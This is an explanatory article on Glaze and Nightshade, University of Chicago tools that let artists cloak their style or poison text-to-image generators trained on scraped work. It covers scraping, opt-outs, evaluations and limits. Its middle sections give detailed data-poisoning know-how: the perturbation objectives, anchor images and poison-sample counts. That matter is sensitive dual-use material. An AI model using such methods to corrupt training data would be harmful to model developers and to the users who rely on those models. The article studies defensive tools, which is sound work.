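# Glaze and Nightshade: tools that let artists poison image generators trained on their work

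## How image generators learn from artists' work, and what poisoning means

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that alter the pixels of a digital picture. People barely notice the change, but an image generator that trains on the picture learns something false. The SAND Lab, a computer security group at the University of Chicago led by professors Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, made both programs. Glaze, released in March 2023, disguises an artist's style. Nightshade, released in early 2024, disrupts the link a generator learns between words and images. A generator trained on enough treated pictures of cars may produce a cow when given the prompt "car". Computer scientists call this kind of interference data poisoning, and they usually study it as a danger to people who build models. The Chicago group gave it to artists to use against model builders who take their work without asking.

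### Pictures, captions and features

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E produce images from written prompts. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. To learn which pictures go with which words, a model needs many images with text attached, which developers can collect cheaply from the web. The code of a web page often includes a short description of each image, called alt text, which browsers show when the image fails to load.

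*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) traces this process for CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image and text pairs. Its curators extracted image addresses and their alt text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They published the addresses and text but not the images, so anyone who wants to train on CommonPool has to download the images from those addresses. LAION-5B, an older collection of the same kind, was used to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Its curators removed pairs whose text was very short or did not match the image, but they did not filter out copyrighted work, as *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) points out.

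An image encoder first turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its features. A second component predicts those features from the caption, and training adjusts this component until its predictions come close to the encoder's output. When a user later types a prompt, the trained component produces features for it and a decoder turns them into pixels. The features can be thought of as coordinates in a "feature space", where pictures with similar subjects or styles lie near each other. The model learns about a picture only through the encoder's output, so changing that output changes what the model learns, even if a person sees no difference in the picture.

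Developers train models in three ways. Base training starts from scratch and uses hundreds of millions of images or more. For the first version of Stable Diffusion, it took about 150,000 hours of processor time and $600,000, according to *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). Because of that cost, developers often prefer continuous training, in which they update an existing base model with newly collected data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each built from an earlier version in this way, so a picture posted today can still be used to train a new version of a model that is years old. In fine-tuning, someone trains a finished base model a little further on a narrow set of images, perhaps 20 works by one artist, which takes under 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card. Twenty pictures are a negligible share of a base training set of five billion, but they can make up an entire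 fine-tuning set. Glaze targets fine-tuning, and Nightshade targets the base model.

### One illustrator's case

Style mimicry means using a model to make new images in a particular artist's style. If the artist is famous, putting their name in the prompt may be enough. Base models learned to associate the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski's name with his style because so many of his captioned works are online. To mimic a less famous artist, someone has to fine-tune a model on that artist's work.

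That happened to Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, in the autumn of 2022. For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed her and the person who did it, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada. Kalu had not known her work before he offered to help another Reddit user who was getting poor results with it. He fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations, which took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. He then published the model for anyone to use, with her name as the phrase that produced the style.

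Mengert learned of it from an email. She told Baio that she would have refused if asked, and that she could not have agreed for many of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned them. She did not think the imitation was good. She said it caught her brush textures and some of her colours but not the characters that get her hired, which made her more bothered that it carried her name. Kalu argued that nobody can copyright a style and that the technology was coming regardless. When he heard how she felt, he took her name off the model. Two days later he released another, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

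### Asking not to be scraped

Website owners can use a small text file, robots.txt, to list which automated programs (crawlers) should stay away and which pages they should not fetch. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs, but the file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many who have heard of it can't use it. More than three quarters of the some 1,180 artists' websites they examined used one of eight hosting services, and of those services only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file. Squarespace offered a setting to turn AI crawlers away, and 17% of the artists there had used it.

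Among the artists who first learned of robots.txt from the survey, 77% doubted that AI companies would obey it. They were partly wrong, because when Liu and colleagues put up test sites, the crawlers that collect training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all obeyed it. Among the major crawlers, only ByteDance's Bytespider did not. Two of the researchers, Shawn Shan and Zhao, also built Glaze, so the result went against their own interest. Compliance was worse across a wider range of bots. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days and found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter.

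Robots.txt would not fully protect artists' images even if the big companies' crawlers always obeyed it. People who download the images listed in CommonPool do not normally identify themselves as OpenAI's crawler or anyone else's, so rules that name those crawlers do not apply to them. Adding a rule after Common Crawl has archived a page does not help either, because the image's address is already in the dataset. Lee and colleagues examined the 50 domains that supply the most images to a sample of CommonPool and found that about 60% of those images came from sites whose terms of service forbid scraping. Robots.txt also cannot stop a student from saving 32 illustrations.

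Some developers offered their own opt-out lists. OpenAI required photographers to submit each work separately with a description, then missed its 2025 deadline for a better tool, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). On the university's podcast Big Brains (2024), Zhao called opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" because a company can ignore its own list and an artist has no technical means of proving it. The painter Kelly McKernan found more than 50 of her paintings in LAION-5B, which is a public dataset. She cannot search a company's private training set, and her own website's logs would show only who had visited, not what happened to copies elsewhere.

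The opt-out signals have since become more uniform, but nothing technical enforces them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now back a common robots.txt line for refusing AI training, each on its own timetable. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers still depend on the companies to honour it. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries and found opt-outs on only 0.7% to 3.8% of them, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic, which had the highest rate, 78% of the opt-outs came from a platform or hosting company's default setting.

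### Perturbation and poisoning

If an artist cannot keep a picture out of a training set, she can still change what the model learns from it. A digital picture is a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. Tiny random changes to many of those numbers have little effect. A perturbation here means a small change that a program has calculated so that people barely see it but the encoder's output changes a lot. The perturbation budget is the limit on how visible that change may be.

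The SAND Lab had already built a tool on this principle before image generators became popular. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wanted to protect people from companies such as Clearview AI, which had gathered more than 3 billion photographs from the internet to train facial recognition. Suppose Alice wants to post a photo x. Fawkes picks a photo t of somebody who looks very different and searches for the perturbation δ that solves

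minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here Φ is the encoder, Dist measures the distance between two lists of features, and ρ is the budget. The aim is to bring the features of Alice's photo as close as possible to those of the other person without visibly changing the photo. A company that trains on such photos gets a model that seems to work, because it recognises the altered pictures of Alice. But when a street camera takes an ordinary picture of her, the model gives someone else's name, because the picture's features are far from the ones it has learned for Alice.

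Data poisoning means placing altered examples in training data to change what the trained model does. Older ways of fooling facial recognition, such as specially printed glasses, work against one known model, and the wearer has to put the glasses on each time. Poisoning alters the model during training, so the person it protects doesn't need to wear anything special afterwards.

The crudest kind of poisoning is dirty-label, where the caption is wrong. Shan, Ding and colleagues give the example of someone who uploads pictures of cats with alt text about dogs. If enough of these pictures enter the training set, a prompt for a dog produces a cat. Visitors to the page would hardly notice, since they seldom see the alt text, but a developer who compares pictures with captions can find the mismatches and delete them. In clean-label poisoning, the picture shows a dog and the caption says "dog",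 so a person checking the pair would find nothing wrong. But the perturbation has moved the picture's features to where cats normally lie, so the model still learns to connect the word with the wrong animal. Fawkes had to be clean-label because Alice can alter her own photos but can't reasonably post them as pictures of somebody else. An artist who wants to show her work under her own name has the same constraint.

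In the laboratory's own tests, Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time and defeated the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ in every trial. Shan, Wenger and colleagues wrote that its main weakness is that friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of the user, and a company that collects enough unaltered ones can undo the protection. They also described the roles as reversed, with the user as the "attacker" and the company that trains the model as the target.

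### From faces to art

Kim Van Deun, a Belgian who had left veterinary science to illustrate fantasy creatures, was one of nearly a million people who downloaded Fawkes. She had wanted it for photographs of herself. In 2022, as image generators spread, she emailed the laboratory to ask whether Fawkes could protect her drawings. The researchers told her it couldn't, but she mentioned that artists were about to hold an online meeting and suggested that the researchers attend. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) dates her email to around June, while the timeline in Shan, Cryan and colleagues' slides for *Glaze* puts the artists' contact in September.

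The Concept Art Association, a professional body, held the meeting in November 2022. The painter Karla Ortiz hosted it, and hundreds of professionals listened. Rutkowski described searching for his name and finding imitations of his work. When the floor opened for questions, Zhao spoke first and offered help. One of his ideas, a fairly conciliatory one, was a tool that would track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. Ortiz preferred a tool that would make a generator produce bananas whenever anyone typed her name.

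Two months later the researchers surveyed 1,207 people, almost all of them full-time, part-time or freelance artists. Of the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce job security for some in the profession, and 78% expected it to affect their own. When shown imitations of 23 artists' styles beside the originals, 77% judged the imitations successful or very successful, whereas Mengert had a low opinion of the imitation of her own work. Many were angrier about the taking of work without permission or pay than about the existence of AI art. These figures probably overstate the alarm among artists in general, because a handful of professionals shared the questionnaire with their own groups, and 91% of the artists who answered had already read extensively about AI art.

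The answers about posting work online are harder to attribute to the choice of respondents, because they concern how artists earn a living. More than 95% post their art online, since that is how clients find them. Of those, 53% had already started posting less or taking work down, or expected to, and 55% of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers. Shan told the University of Chicago news service that some artists had begun to upload only low-resolution copies, which also loses them jobs.

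Artists needed a tool that let them keep posting their work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues tried Fawkes on art, but it protected the images poorly, even with visible changes. Facial recognition needs only the features that distinguish one person from another, and a small change to an image can shift those features a long way. An image generator has to be able to rebuild the whole picture, so its encoder also keeps the objects, their positions, the colours and the brushwork. A perturbation that targets all of these at once reaches the limit on how much it can alter the image before it has shifted any of them far. The researchers would have to target style alone, and nobody had a mathematical definition of style.

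## How Glaze disguises an artist's style

To compare Glaze with older cloaks, Shan and colleagues ran Fawkes on art, using the same image encoder as Glaze and a random work by another artist as the target. They then fine-tuned models on the cloaked pictures and showed the imitations to artists, who judged the protection successful only 41% of the time. Two similar programs did worse. LowKey, another tool for faces, moves a picture's features away from their starting point without a specific target. PhotoGuard, a tool against AI photo editing, shrinks all the features towards zero. All three had the same perturbation budget as Glaze, but applied it to every feature of the picture.

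Suppose an artist has painted a woman at a window, and Fawkes selects someone else's seascape as its target. To bring the painting's features closer to the seascape's, Fawkes has to shift those representing the woman towards the sea, the window towards the horizon, and the palette and brushwork towards the other artist's. Most of these changes don't help the artist, who doesn't mind if a model learns that she paints women at windows, as long as it can't imitate her style.

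Style is hard to isolate because it does not occupy a fixed set of features. Impressionism probably has more to do with colour and cubism with shape, and two paintings in the same style can show it differently. The researchers avoided having to define style by using style transfer, an existing technique that repaints a picture in another style but keeps its subject and layout. Nearly all the difference between the original and the repainted target is style, so nearly all the perturbation goes toward changing style. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*, Zhao described this as using the model to learn which parts of an image matter most to style.

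### One portrait, step by step

The university's article illustrates the effect with a realistic portrait by Karla Ortiz and an imitation that looks like a Van Gogh. Glaze would process a portrait like hers as follows.

Glaze starts by choosing a target style. It runs a set of Ortiz's works through the image encoder and averages their features to get one point in feature space for her style. It does the same with a few works in each candidate style. In the published experiments, the researchers collected 1,119 candidates from WikiArt, a public dataset of paintings, by searching for artists and genres such as Monet and Impressionism. Glaze ranks the candidates by their distance from Ortiz's point, keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentiles and picks one at random.

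A target style too close to the artist's own might make no visible difference to the imitations. Impressionism and Fauvism, for example, are separate movements, but many people can't tell them apart. Shan and colleagues don't explain the upper limit on distance, though a very distant style would presumably need a larger shift than the budget allows. They advise artists to keep the same target for all their work, so that every picture pulls the model in the same direction.

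If the draw produces Van Gogh, Glaze gives the portrait to a style-transfer model with a prompt asking for an oil painting by Van Gogh. Stable Diffusion can serve as this model and also supply the encoder. The result shows the same sitter in the same pose, but in Van Gogh's style. Ortiz never posts this copy, which serves only as a target for the last step.

That step is the search for the style cloak, the perturbation δ that solves

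minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the portrait, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is the copy in that style. Φ is the encoder, as in the formula for Fawkes. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of features, so the first term is small when the encoder's outputs for the cloaked portrait and the Van Gogh copy are close.

The second term keeps the change hard to see. LPIPS measures how different two images look to a person, here the portrait with and without δ. The budget p is the highest score allowed. As long as the score stays below p, max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0) equals zero and the program can work on the features alone. Above p, the penalty grows with the score, at a rate set by α. In the experiments, p was 0.05.

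The program works out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats this 500 times. One picture took an average of 1.2 minutes on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. The calculation differs from Fawkes only in how it enforces the budget and in using a restyled copy of the artist's own picture instead of a photo of a stranger.

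Ortiz then posts the cloaked portrait under her own name. It still looks like her work to a mimic who downloads it. Captioning software also described cloaked pictures correctly in the researchers' tests, probably because captions depend on the subject and Glaze mainly targets style. Glaze is a clean-label method because the picture, the caption and the artist's name all match. The mimic adds her name to each picture's caption and fine-tunes a base model on the captioned pictures. The model learns to associate "Karla Ortiz" with features shifted partway towards Van Gogh's style, so when the mimic prompts it for a new portrait by her, the result shows his brushwork.

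The cloak can work even if it moves the features only part of the way to the other style. A facial recognition model outputs one name, and a small shift may leave that name unchanged. An image generator has no such threshold, so any shift in what it has learned about a style alters the pictures it produces, usually into a blend of the two styles. Thick Van Gogh strokes across a realistic face often look incoherent, which spoils the picture for anyone who wanted an imitation Ortiz.

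### How well it worked in the original tests

Four living artists each gave the researchers 26 to 34 unpublished works. The team checked that none of these were in the public datasets used to train image generators. They also took 30 works by each of 195 historical artists, including Monet and Van Gogh, from WikiArt. For each artist, they fine-tuned a model on 80% of the works, then prompted it with captions of the rest. They used two base models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newest version at the time, and DALL-E-mega, an open model based on OpenAI's first DALL-E.

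Nobody can measure style exactly, so the researchers relied mainly on human judgement to test Glaze. They recruited 1,156 artists, who saw four original works beside four imitations and rated the protection's success on a five-point scale. The imitations were of 13 artists, the four living ones and nine of the historical ones. The table gives the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful".

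| Base model | Artists imitated | Without Glaze | With Glaze (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Living | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL-E-mega | Living | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL-E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |

Almost a third of the raters judged protection successful for DALL-E-mega even when there was none, because that model draws worse and its imitations were poor anyway. A high rating therefore means that an imitation was unconvincing, either because the style had changed or because the picture was bad, and the difference may not matter to an artist worried about losing commissions.

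The raters came from the community that had asked for the tool, and more than 88% said they would like to use it, so they may have been biased in its favor. But an automated test gave similar results. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text label fits a picture, picked the three most likely genres for each imitation. The artist's own genre was missing from those three at least 96% of the time with Glaze, compared with 1% to 6% of the time without it.

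Mimics often generate many pictures and keep the best, so the researchers also generated 100 imitations per prompt from models trained on cloaked art. In 4.3% of cases at least one of the 100 fell into the artist's genre, but raters still judged those pictures to be failed imitations more than 94% of the time.

An artist doesn't know which model a mimic will choose. When the researchers computed cloaks with one encoder and fine-tuned a model that used another, the rated protection stayed above 90%. They also uploaded works to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images using an undisclosed method. Protection was about 92% for cloaked works, compared with 6% to 7% for uncloaked ones.

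Most working artists also have years of uncloaked pictures online. A follow-up study with 151 of the artists tested whether Glaze still works when a mimic trains on both cloaked and uncloaked pictures. When only a quarter of the pictures were cloaked, the artists still rated the protection successful 87% of the time. But among artists who already had work online, just over 40% expected to post enough in the next year for cloaked pictures to make up more than 20% of their total. The others would take longer unless they replaced old pictures with cloaked versions. Some may not need to, because 81% said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about someone stealing an old style.

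The paper won a distinguished paper award at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, in August 2023, according to the Glaze Project, as the team now calls itself. The results depended more on the exact training set-up than these tests suggested. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that protection dropped markedly when they fine-tuned the same version of Stable Diffusion with a different off-the-shelf script, even without trying to remove the cloaks.

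### How much change artists would accept

A larger budget disguises the style better but makes the changes to the artwork more visible. To find out how much visible change artists would accept, Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 participants three pairs of original and cloaked works and asked whether they would post the cloaked one on their own website instead of the original. At p = 0.05, more than 92% were willing or very willing. Reducing the budget to 0.03 raised this only to 94.3%, so the researchers chose 0.05.

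At a budget of p = 0.2, where anyone can see the change, nearly a third of artists were still willing to accept it. Many said that losing their style would be far worse than a blemish on a picture. More than 80% already watermarked their work or posted it at low resolution, so they were used to making their pictures look slightly worse. But the bigger budget would have given them little extra protection. Rated protection on Stable Diffusion was 93.3% at p = 0.05, 95.9% at 0.1 and 96.1% at 0.2.

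These are averages over many kinds of art, and changes made under the same budget can be more visible in some pictures than in others. The Glaze Project warns on its website that they stand out more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Oil paint or pencil hatching hides them better than a cartoon sky does.

### Styles that models already know

Glaze protects against someone who fine-tunes a model on one artist's work. According to the same web page, Glaze has little or no effect when a base model has already learned the style, as with Impressionism, Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime.

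This is consistent with the 93% score for historical artists, a set that included Van Gogh, because the test assumed a mimic who fine-tunes a model on cloaked paintings. Fine-tuning on cloaked Van Goghs does pull the model away from his style, but a person who wants a fake Van Gogh has no reason to do it, since typing his name into the base model is enough. The same is true of Greg Rutkowski.

Established artists have a related problem even if no base model knows their names. Their styles have usually settled, and collectors of training data downloaded many of their pictures years ago. A mimic can fine-tune on those older works alone, so altering new pictures won't prevent the mimicry. Shan and colleagues say these artists have to rely on art websites to offer opt-outs and removal.

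Glaze is also aimed mainly at Stable Diffusion models. In VentureBeat's *Glaze 2 new version of anti-AI scraping tool for artists launches* (2024), Zhao said most people who mimic artists use Stable Diffusion because anyone can download and fine-tune it. He saw no easy way to mimic an individual artist with closed systems such as DALL-E 3 or Adobe's Firefly.

### From the beta to version 2.2

The beta came out in March 2023 with two settings, one for the strength of the cloak and one for how long the program searched for a good cloak. Thacker (2023) reported in *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’* that the slowest setting took about an hour per picture on a laptop. Version 1.0 followed on 28 June. Its reworked algorithm placed more of the change where people were less likely to notice it, which made cloaked pictures look less noisy and helped with comics and anime.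 It also gave limited protection against image-to-image tools, which start from an existing picture as well as a prompt and need no fine-tuning.

After cloaking a picture, early versions of Glaze used CLIP to check the result and warned the artist if the protection was too weak. In autumn 2023 the researchers found that this check was unreliable for some styles. According to the Glaze Project, it detected whether enough of the new style appeared in the imitations, but not how much of the old style remained, so some artists passed while their own style was still recognisable. That October the team removed the check from WebGlaze, the browser version for artists without powerful computers. WebGlaze now assigns each artist to a broad style category and recommends a strength for that category, which the team chose by running many complete tests and looking at the results. The genre test in the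 2023 paper was a different calculation, but it also relied on CLIP and did not measure picture quality, which is a reason to give the artists' ratings more weight.

A bug in Glaze 1.1 added conspicuous artifacts to pictures, and the team fixed it in February 2024, according to Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024). Version 2.0, released that April, ran about 50% faster on most computers and more than five times faster on recent Macs, CG Channel reported in *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* (2024). The developers also said that it protected better against Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and the newer SDXL, especially for smooth styles such as anime, and that its changes were harder to see.

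Hönig and colleagues, who were not part of the Glaze team, wrote in an appendix reposted by the technology site HackerNoon that version 2.0 added more visible changes than its predecessor, spread evenly over the picture. They tested only one artist, a cartoonist, at the highest strength, so their result doesn't rule out less visible changes at ordinary settings.

Version 2.1, released in mid-2024, adjusted the algorithm to resist a removal method that the same researchers had developed. The Glaze Project called the changes short-term and promised a stronger update. When Shan and colleagues announced version 2.2, the current version, they mentioned support for Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards on Windows but no change to the algorithm.

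Outsiders can't examine these changes directly because the team keeps the code private to make attacks harder to design. The formula and the 93% figure apply to the 2023 version. The release notes for later versions include speeds and general claims of improvement, but no new ratings from artists.

### Why the same cloak protects some pictures better

An artist can learn little from an average rating about how well a particular picture will be protected. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, studied how much protection varies between pictures. They applied six methods other than Glaze, each at nine strengths, to 300 artworks, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one protected picture at a time.

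They scored each picture with the formula

s = (Sₒ − Sₚ) / (Sₒ − S_b)

where each S is the average similarity in style between the artwork and a set of generated images. Sₒ comes from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected picture, Sₚ from one fine-tuned on the protected picture, and S_b from the base model with no fine-tuning. If those similarities were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the score would be 0.6. A score of 0 means that the protection achieved nothing, and a score of 1 means that the mimic might as well not have fine-tuned.

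Pictures with the same protection got very different scores. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random numbers also changed the scores, but the spread between artworks was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large. Differences in how visible the changes were explained only a small part of the spread between artworks. For example, two works with similar texture and equally visible changes scored 0.95 and 0.02 under the same method.

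Five raters set the pass mark at the score where about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. Kang and colleagues then applied the same method at the same strength to every picture, with an average LPIPS of at most 0.15. About 18% of all the works failed to reach the mark, compared with 48% of the hardest quarter.

Works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Complex texture was one cause. On the main measure of style, the quarter of works with the most complex texture scored 0.17 lower on average than the quarter with the simplest. Texture was only part of the explanation, because the collection with the most flat design and modern digital art was also the hardest to protect. Glaze's developers also told users that protection is easier to remove from smooth art and advised a stronger setting for it.

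When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a portfolio of four or five cloaked works by one artist, protection varied between portfolios about as much as it did between single pictures.

Glaze probably has the same unevenness. All six methods ranked the groups of easy and hard works in the same order, and one of them, StyleGuard, targets style features as Glaze does. The Glaze team also set a different strength for each category of style, which suggests that they had seen large differences. The study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for protection designed for newer generators such as Flux and Qwen-Image, which are built differently from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

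Kang and colleagues used the pattern to build PATINA, a program that briefly protects a picture as a trial, predicts how every method and strength would perform on it, and picks the weakest option likely to pass. With the same limit on average visibility, this cut failures from 18% to 4% overall and from 48% to 3% among the hardest quarter of pictures. PATINA also warns the artist when no option is likely to work. WebGlaze users have had no such warning since the CLIP check was removed. Two pictures from the same artist also get the same recommended strength there, even if one is much harder to protect.

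## How Nightshade changes what a model thinks a word means

Glaze gives little protection to a style that a base model has already learned. Nightshade attacks the base model itself, so when it changes what the model associates with a word, the error affects everyone who uses the model.

When Shan, Ding and colleagues posted their paper in October 2023, poisoning an image generator seemed out of reach for a group of artists. Older attacks typically needed poison to make up close to 20% of the training data, and base models train on hundreds of millions of pictures. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a 2024 follow-up from the same laboratory, Ding, Li and colleagues wrote that many people believed the size of these training sets would protect the models.

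### Few pictures for any one word

A poisoner who wants to change what a model thinks "dragon" means has to outweigh only the pictures from which the model learns that word, not the whole training set. There are far fewer of those pictures, because a picture of a bicycle, for example, teaches the model almost nothing about dragons.

Shan, Ding and colleagues counted the image-caption pairs that mention "dragon" in LAION-Aesthetic, a part of LAION-5B that its curators selected for visual appeal. The word appeared in 0.049% of the captions, or roughly 294,000 of about 600 million pairs. Captions with closely related words also shape what a model learns about dragons, so the researchers counted those too. They used a text encoder, which turns words into features much as an image encoder does with pictures, and treated two words as related if their features were about as close together as those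 of synonyms. Including related words raised the share to 0.104%, or some 624,000 pairs. "Dragon" is more common than most of the words they counted, more than 92% of which each appeared in under 0.04% of captions.

Most concepts appear rarely in training data, a pattern that Nightshade's developers called concept sparsity. A concept is any word or phrase that a prompt can contain, such as "dog" or "fantasy art". Researchers outside the Nightshade team found the same pattern. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) measured how often concepts occur in several large training sets, including LAION-Aesthetic, and found that over two thirds were almost absent relative to the size of the data. Concepts that were rare in one set also tended to be rare in the others, although different people had assembled the sets by different rules, which suggests that the sparsity comes from the web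 itself.

The same researchers found that the picture and caption disagreed in about 14% of LAION-Aesthetic pairs, so some of those 294,000 "dragon" captions presumably belong to pictures with no dragon in them. Models still learn the word, probably because accidental mismatches push them in different directions, one towards a book cover and another towards a restaurant, and largely cancel out. A poisoner can create mismatches that all push the model towards the same wrong meaning.

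### The simple attack

Dirty-label poisoning pairs pictures with the wrong captions, such as cats captioned as dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues first tried this method, and it took 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pictures to change what a model drew. Shan's doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), includes examples from SDXL, the newest Stable Diffusion model at the time of the tests. With 500 poisoned samples the model still drew recognisable dogs, but with 1,000 it plainly did not.

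So even a crude attack needed far fewer than millions of pictures. But artists would still have had to produce a lot of them, and a developer could filter out any whose captions didn't match.

The number is large partly because an ordinary caption, such as one about a dog waiting outside a café while its owner reads the paper, spreads its effect over half a dozen words. Photographs of cats also differ in breed, pose, light and background, so each one pulls the model's idea of "dog" in a slightly different direction. The model changes a little with each batch of training examples, and conflicting changes partly cancel out.

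### Nightshade's three steps

To make a model learn that "dog" means "cat", for example, Nightshade removes as much of that disagreement as it can and then hides the result inside real pictures of dogs.

Nightshade starts with a collection of real pictures and their captions. It selects captions whose features are close to those of a plain phrase such as "a photo of a dog", which keeps captions that are mostly about a dog and leaves out the café scene. The program will then alter the picture that came with each selected caption.

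Nightshade then creates target images, called anchor images, by repeatedly prompting an image generator with "a photo of a cat" rather than collecting real photographs. The generated cats tend to be typical ones, large in the frame and easy to recognise, because they reflect what the generator has already learned about cats. The published experiments used an unpoisoned SDXL model to make the anchors.

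In the last step, the program pairs each dog photo x with an anchor image a and searches for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(a)), subject to |δ| < p

This calculation is almost the same as the one in Fawkes, but with a synthetic cat in place of a stranger's face. The researchers set the budget p at an LPIPS score of 0.07, versus 0.05 for Glaze, so Nightshade's changes can be somewhat easier to see.

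Unlike Glaze, Nightshade changes everything the encoder represents about an image, because it aims to make the model produce, for example, a cat when asked for a dog. It can also attack styles by teaching the model to associate "fantasy art" with another kind of art.

The finished sample is a dog photo with an accurate caption, which makes it "clean-label." Captioning software also identifies a dog, so developers who replace the original caption still pair the image with the word "dog." After training on enough of these samples, a model prompted for "a photo of a dog" generates a clean image of a cat, with no trace of the perturbation.

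That outcome depends on every sample for "dog" steering the model toward the same concept. If one person chose cats, another teapots and a third trees, their samples would be inconsistent, as accidental mismatches are. The outcome also depends on timing, because treating a picture has no effect on copies that a company has already downloaded, as Shan confirmed to Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade*.

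### What the original tests found

Shan, Ding and colleagues tested poisoning in two situations. In one, they trained a small model from scratch on 1 million text-image pairs. In the other, they imitated continuous training by updating three already trained models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 pairs each. In both, they mixed poison samples into otherwise clean data. They then prompted each model for the poisoned concept and used CLIP and human raters to check whether the images showed that concept or the destination concept.

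Nightshade succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poison samples and more than 84% of the time with 200. In one example, 50 samples made SDXL very likely to draw a cow when asked for a car. The simple attack required at least ten times as many.

The researchers also examined cross-attention, the part of a diffusion model that connects each word of the prompt to a region of the picture. It can be displayed as a map. After poisoning, the map for "hat" highlighted a banana, and the map for "handbag" highlighted a fork. Ding and colleagues found the same effect when they mixed 200 poison samples for "bird" into a 20,000-pair update. The map for "bird" showed the outline of a chandelier. As intended, the attack had changed the link between the word and what the model draws. When the researchers poisoned "fish" instead, the model still drew birds correctly.

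Poisoning one word also affected some related words. An SDXL model trained on 200 poison samples for "dog" also failed on "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", which no sample had targeted. Poisoning "fantasy art" damaged images for prompts about a dragon and about a castle in *The Lord of the Rings*, while unrelated prompts changed little. The text encoder places related words close together, so a model that learns a false meaning for one word partly learns it for the others. Without this spread, a user could get round a poisoned "dog" by typing "puppy".

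Several attacks can also work in the same model. The researchers poisoned "dog" and "fantasy art" together, and each attack kept its effect when a single prompt contained both. Nightshade still worked after the researchers trained a poisoned model further on clean pictures alone.

### Whether the poison works on other models

As with Glaze, an artist can't know which model will train on her pictures, so Shan, Ding and colleagues made poisoned images with one model and tested them on the others. The attack succeeded at least 72% of the time.

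Some of this success may come from similarities between the models. Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion use the same image encoder, according to Ding and colleagues, and SDXL uses one of the same design that its developers retrained on better images. DeepFloyd has a different architecture, so these similarities can't be the whole explanation.

The laboratory later became more pessimistic about whether poison made for one model would work on others. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote that this type of poison requires knowledge of the target model's feature space, and that samples made for one model probably have little effect on others. Shan, Zhao and Zheng, who had all worked on Nightshade, co-wrote the paper. The researchers had a reason to stress this limitation, since they were introducing a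 different attack that avoids it. The new attack alters a picture so that captioning software describes it wrongly, and the software itself then produces the mismatched pair of image and caption.

The two statements are consistent if the poison transfers well among models from 2022 and 2023 but less well to later designs such as Flux. The 72% figure is evidence only for the earlier models. An artist whose pictures might be used to train a future model is safer not counting on transfer.

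### Breaking the whole model

Poisoning one word leaves most of a model usable. Shan, Ding and colleagues tested what happens when many people attack many words at once. They poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 samples each, then prompted the model for pictures of other things.

The Nightshade paper measures the effect of poisoning with FID, a score that compares the features of a large set of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID means a closer match. Poisoning raised SDXL's score from 15.0 to 39.6. Its pictures had become worse in general, including those for words nobody had attacked.

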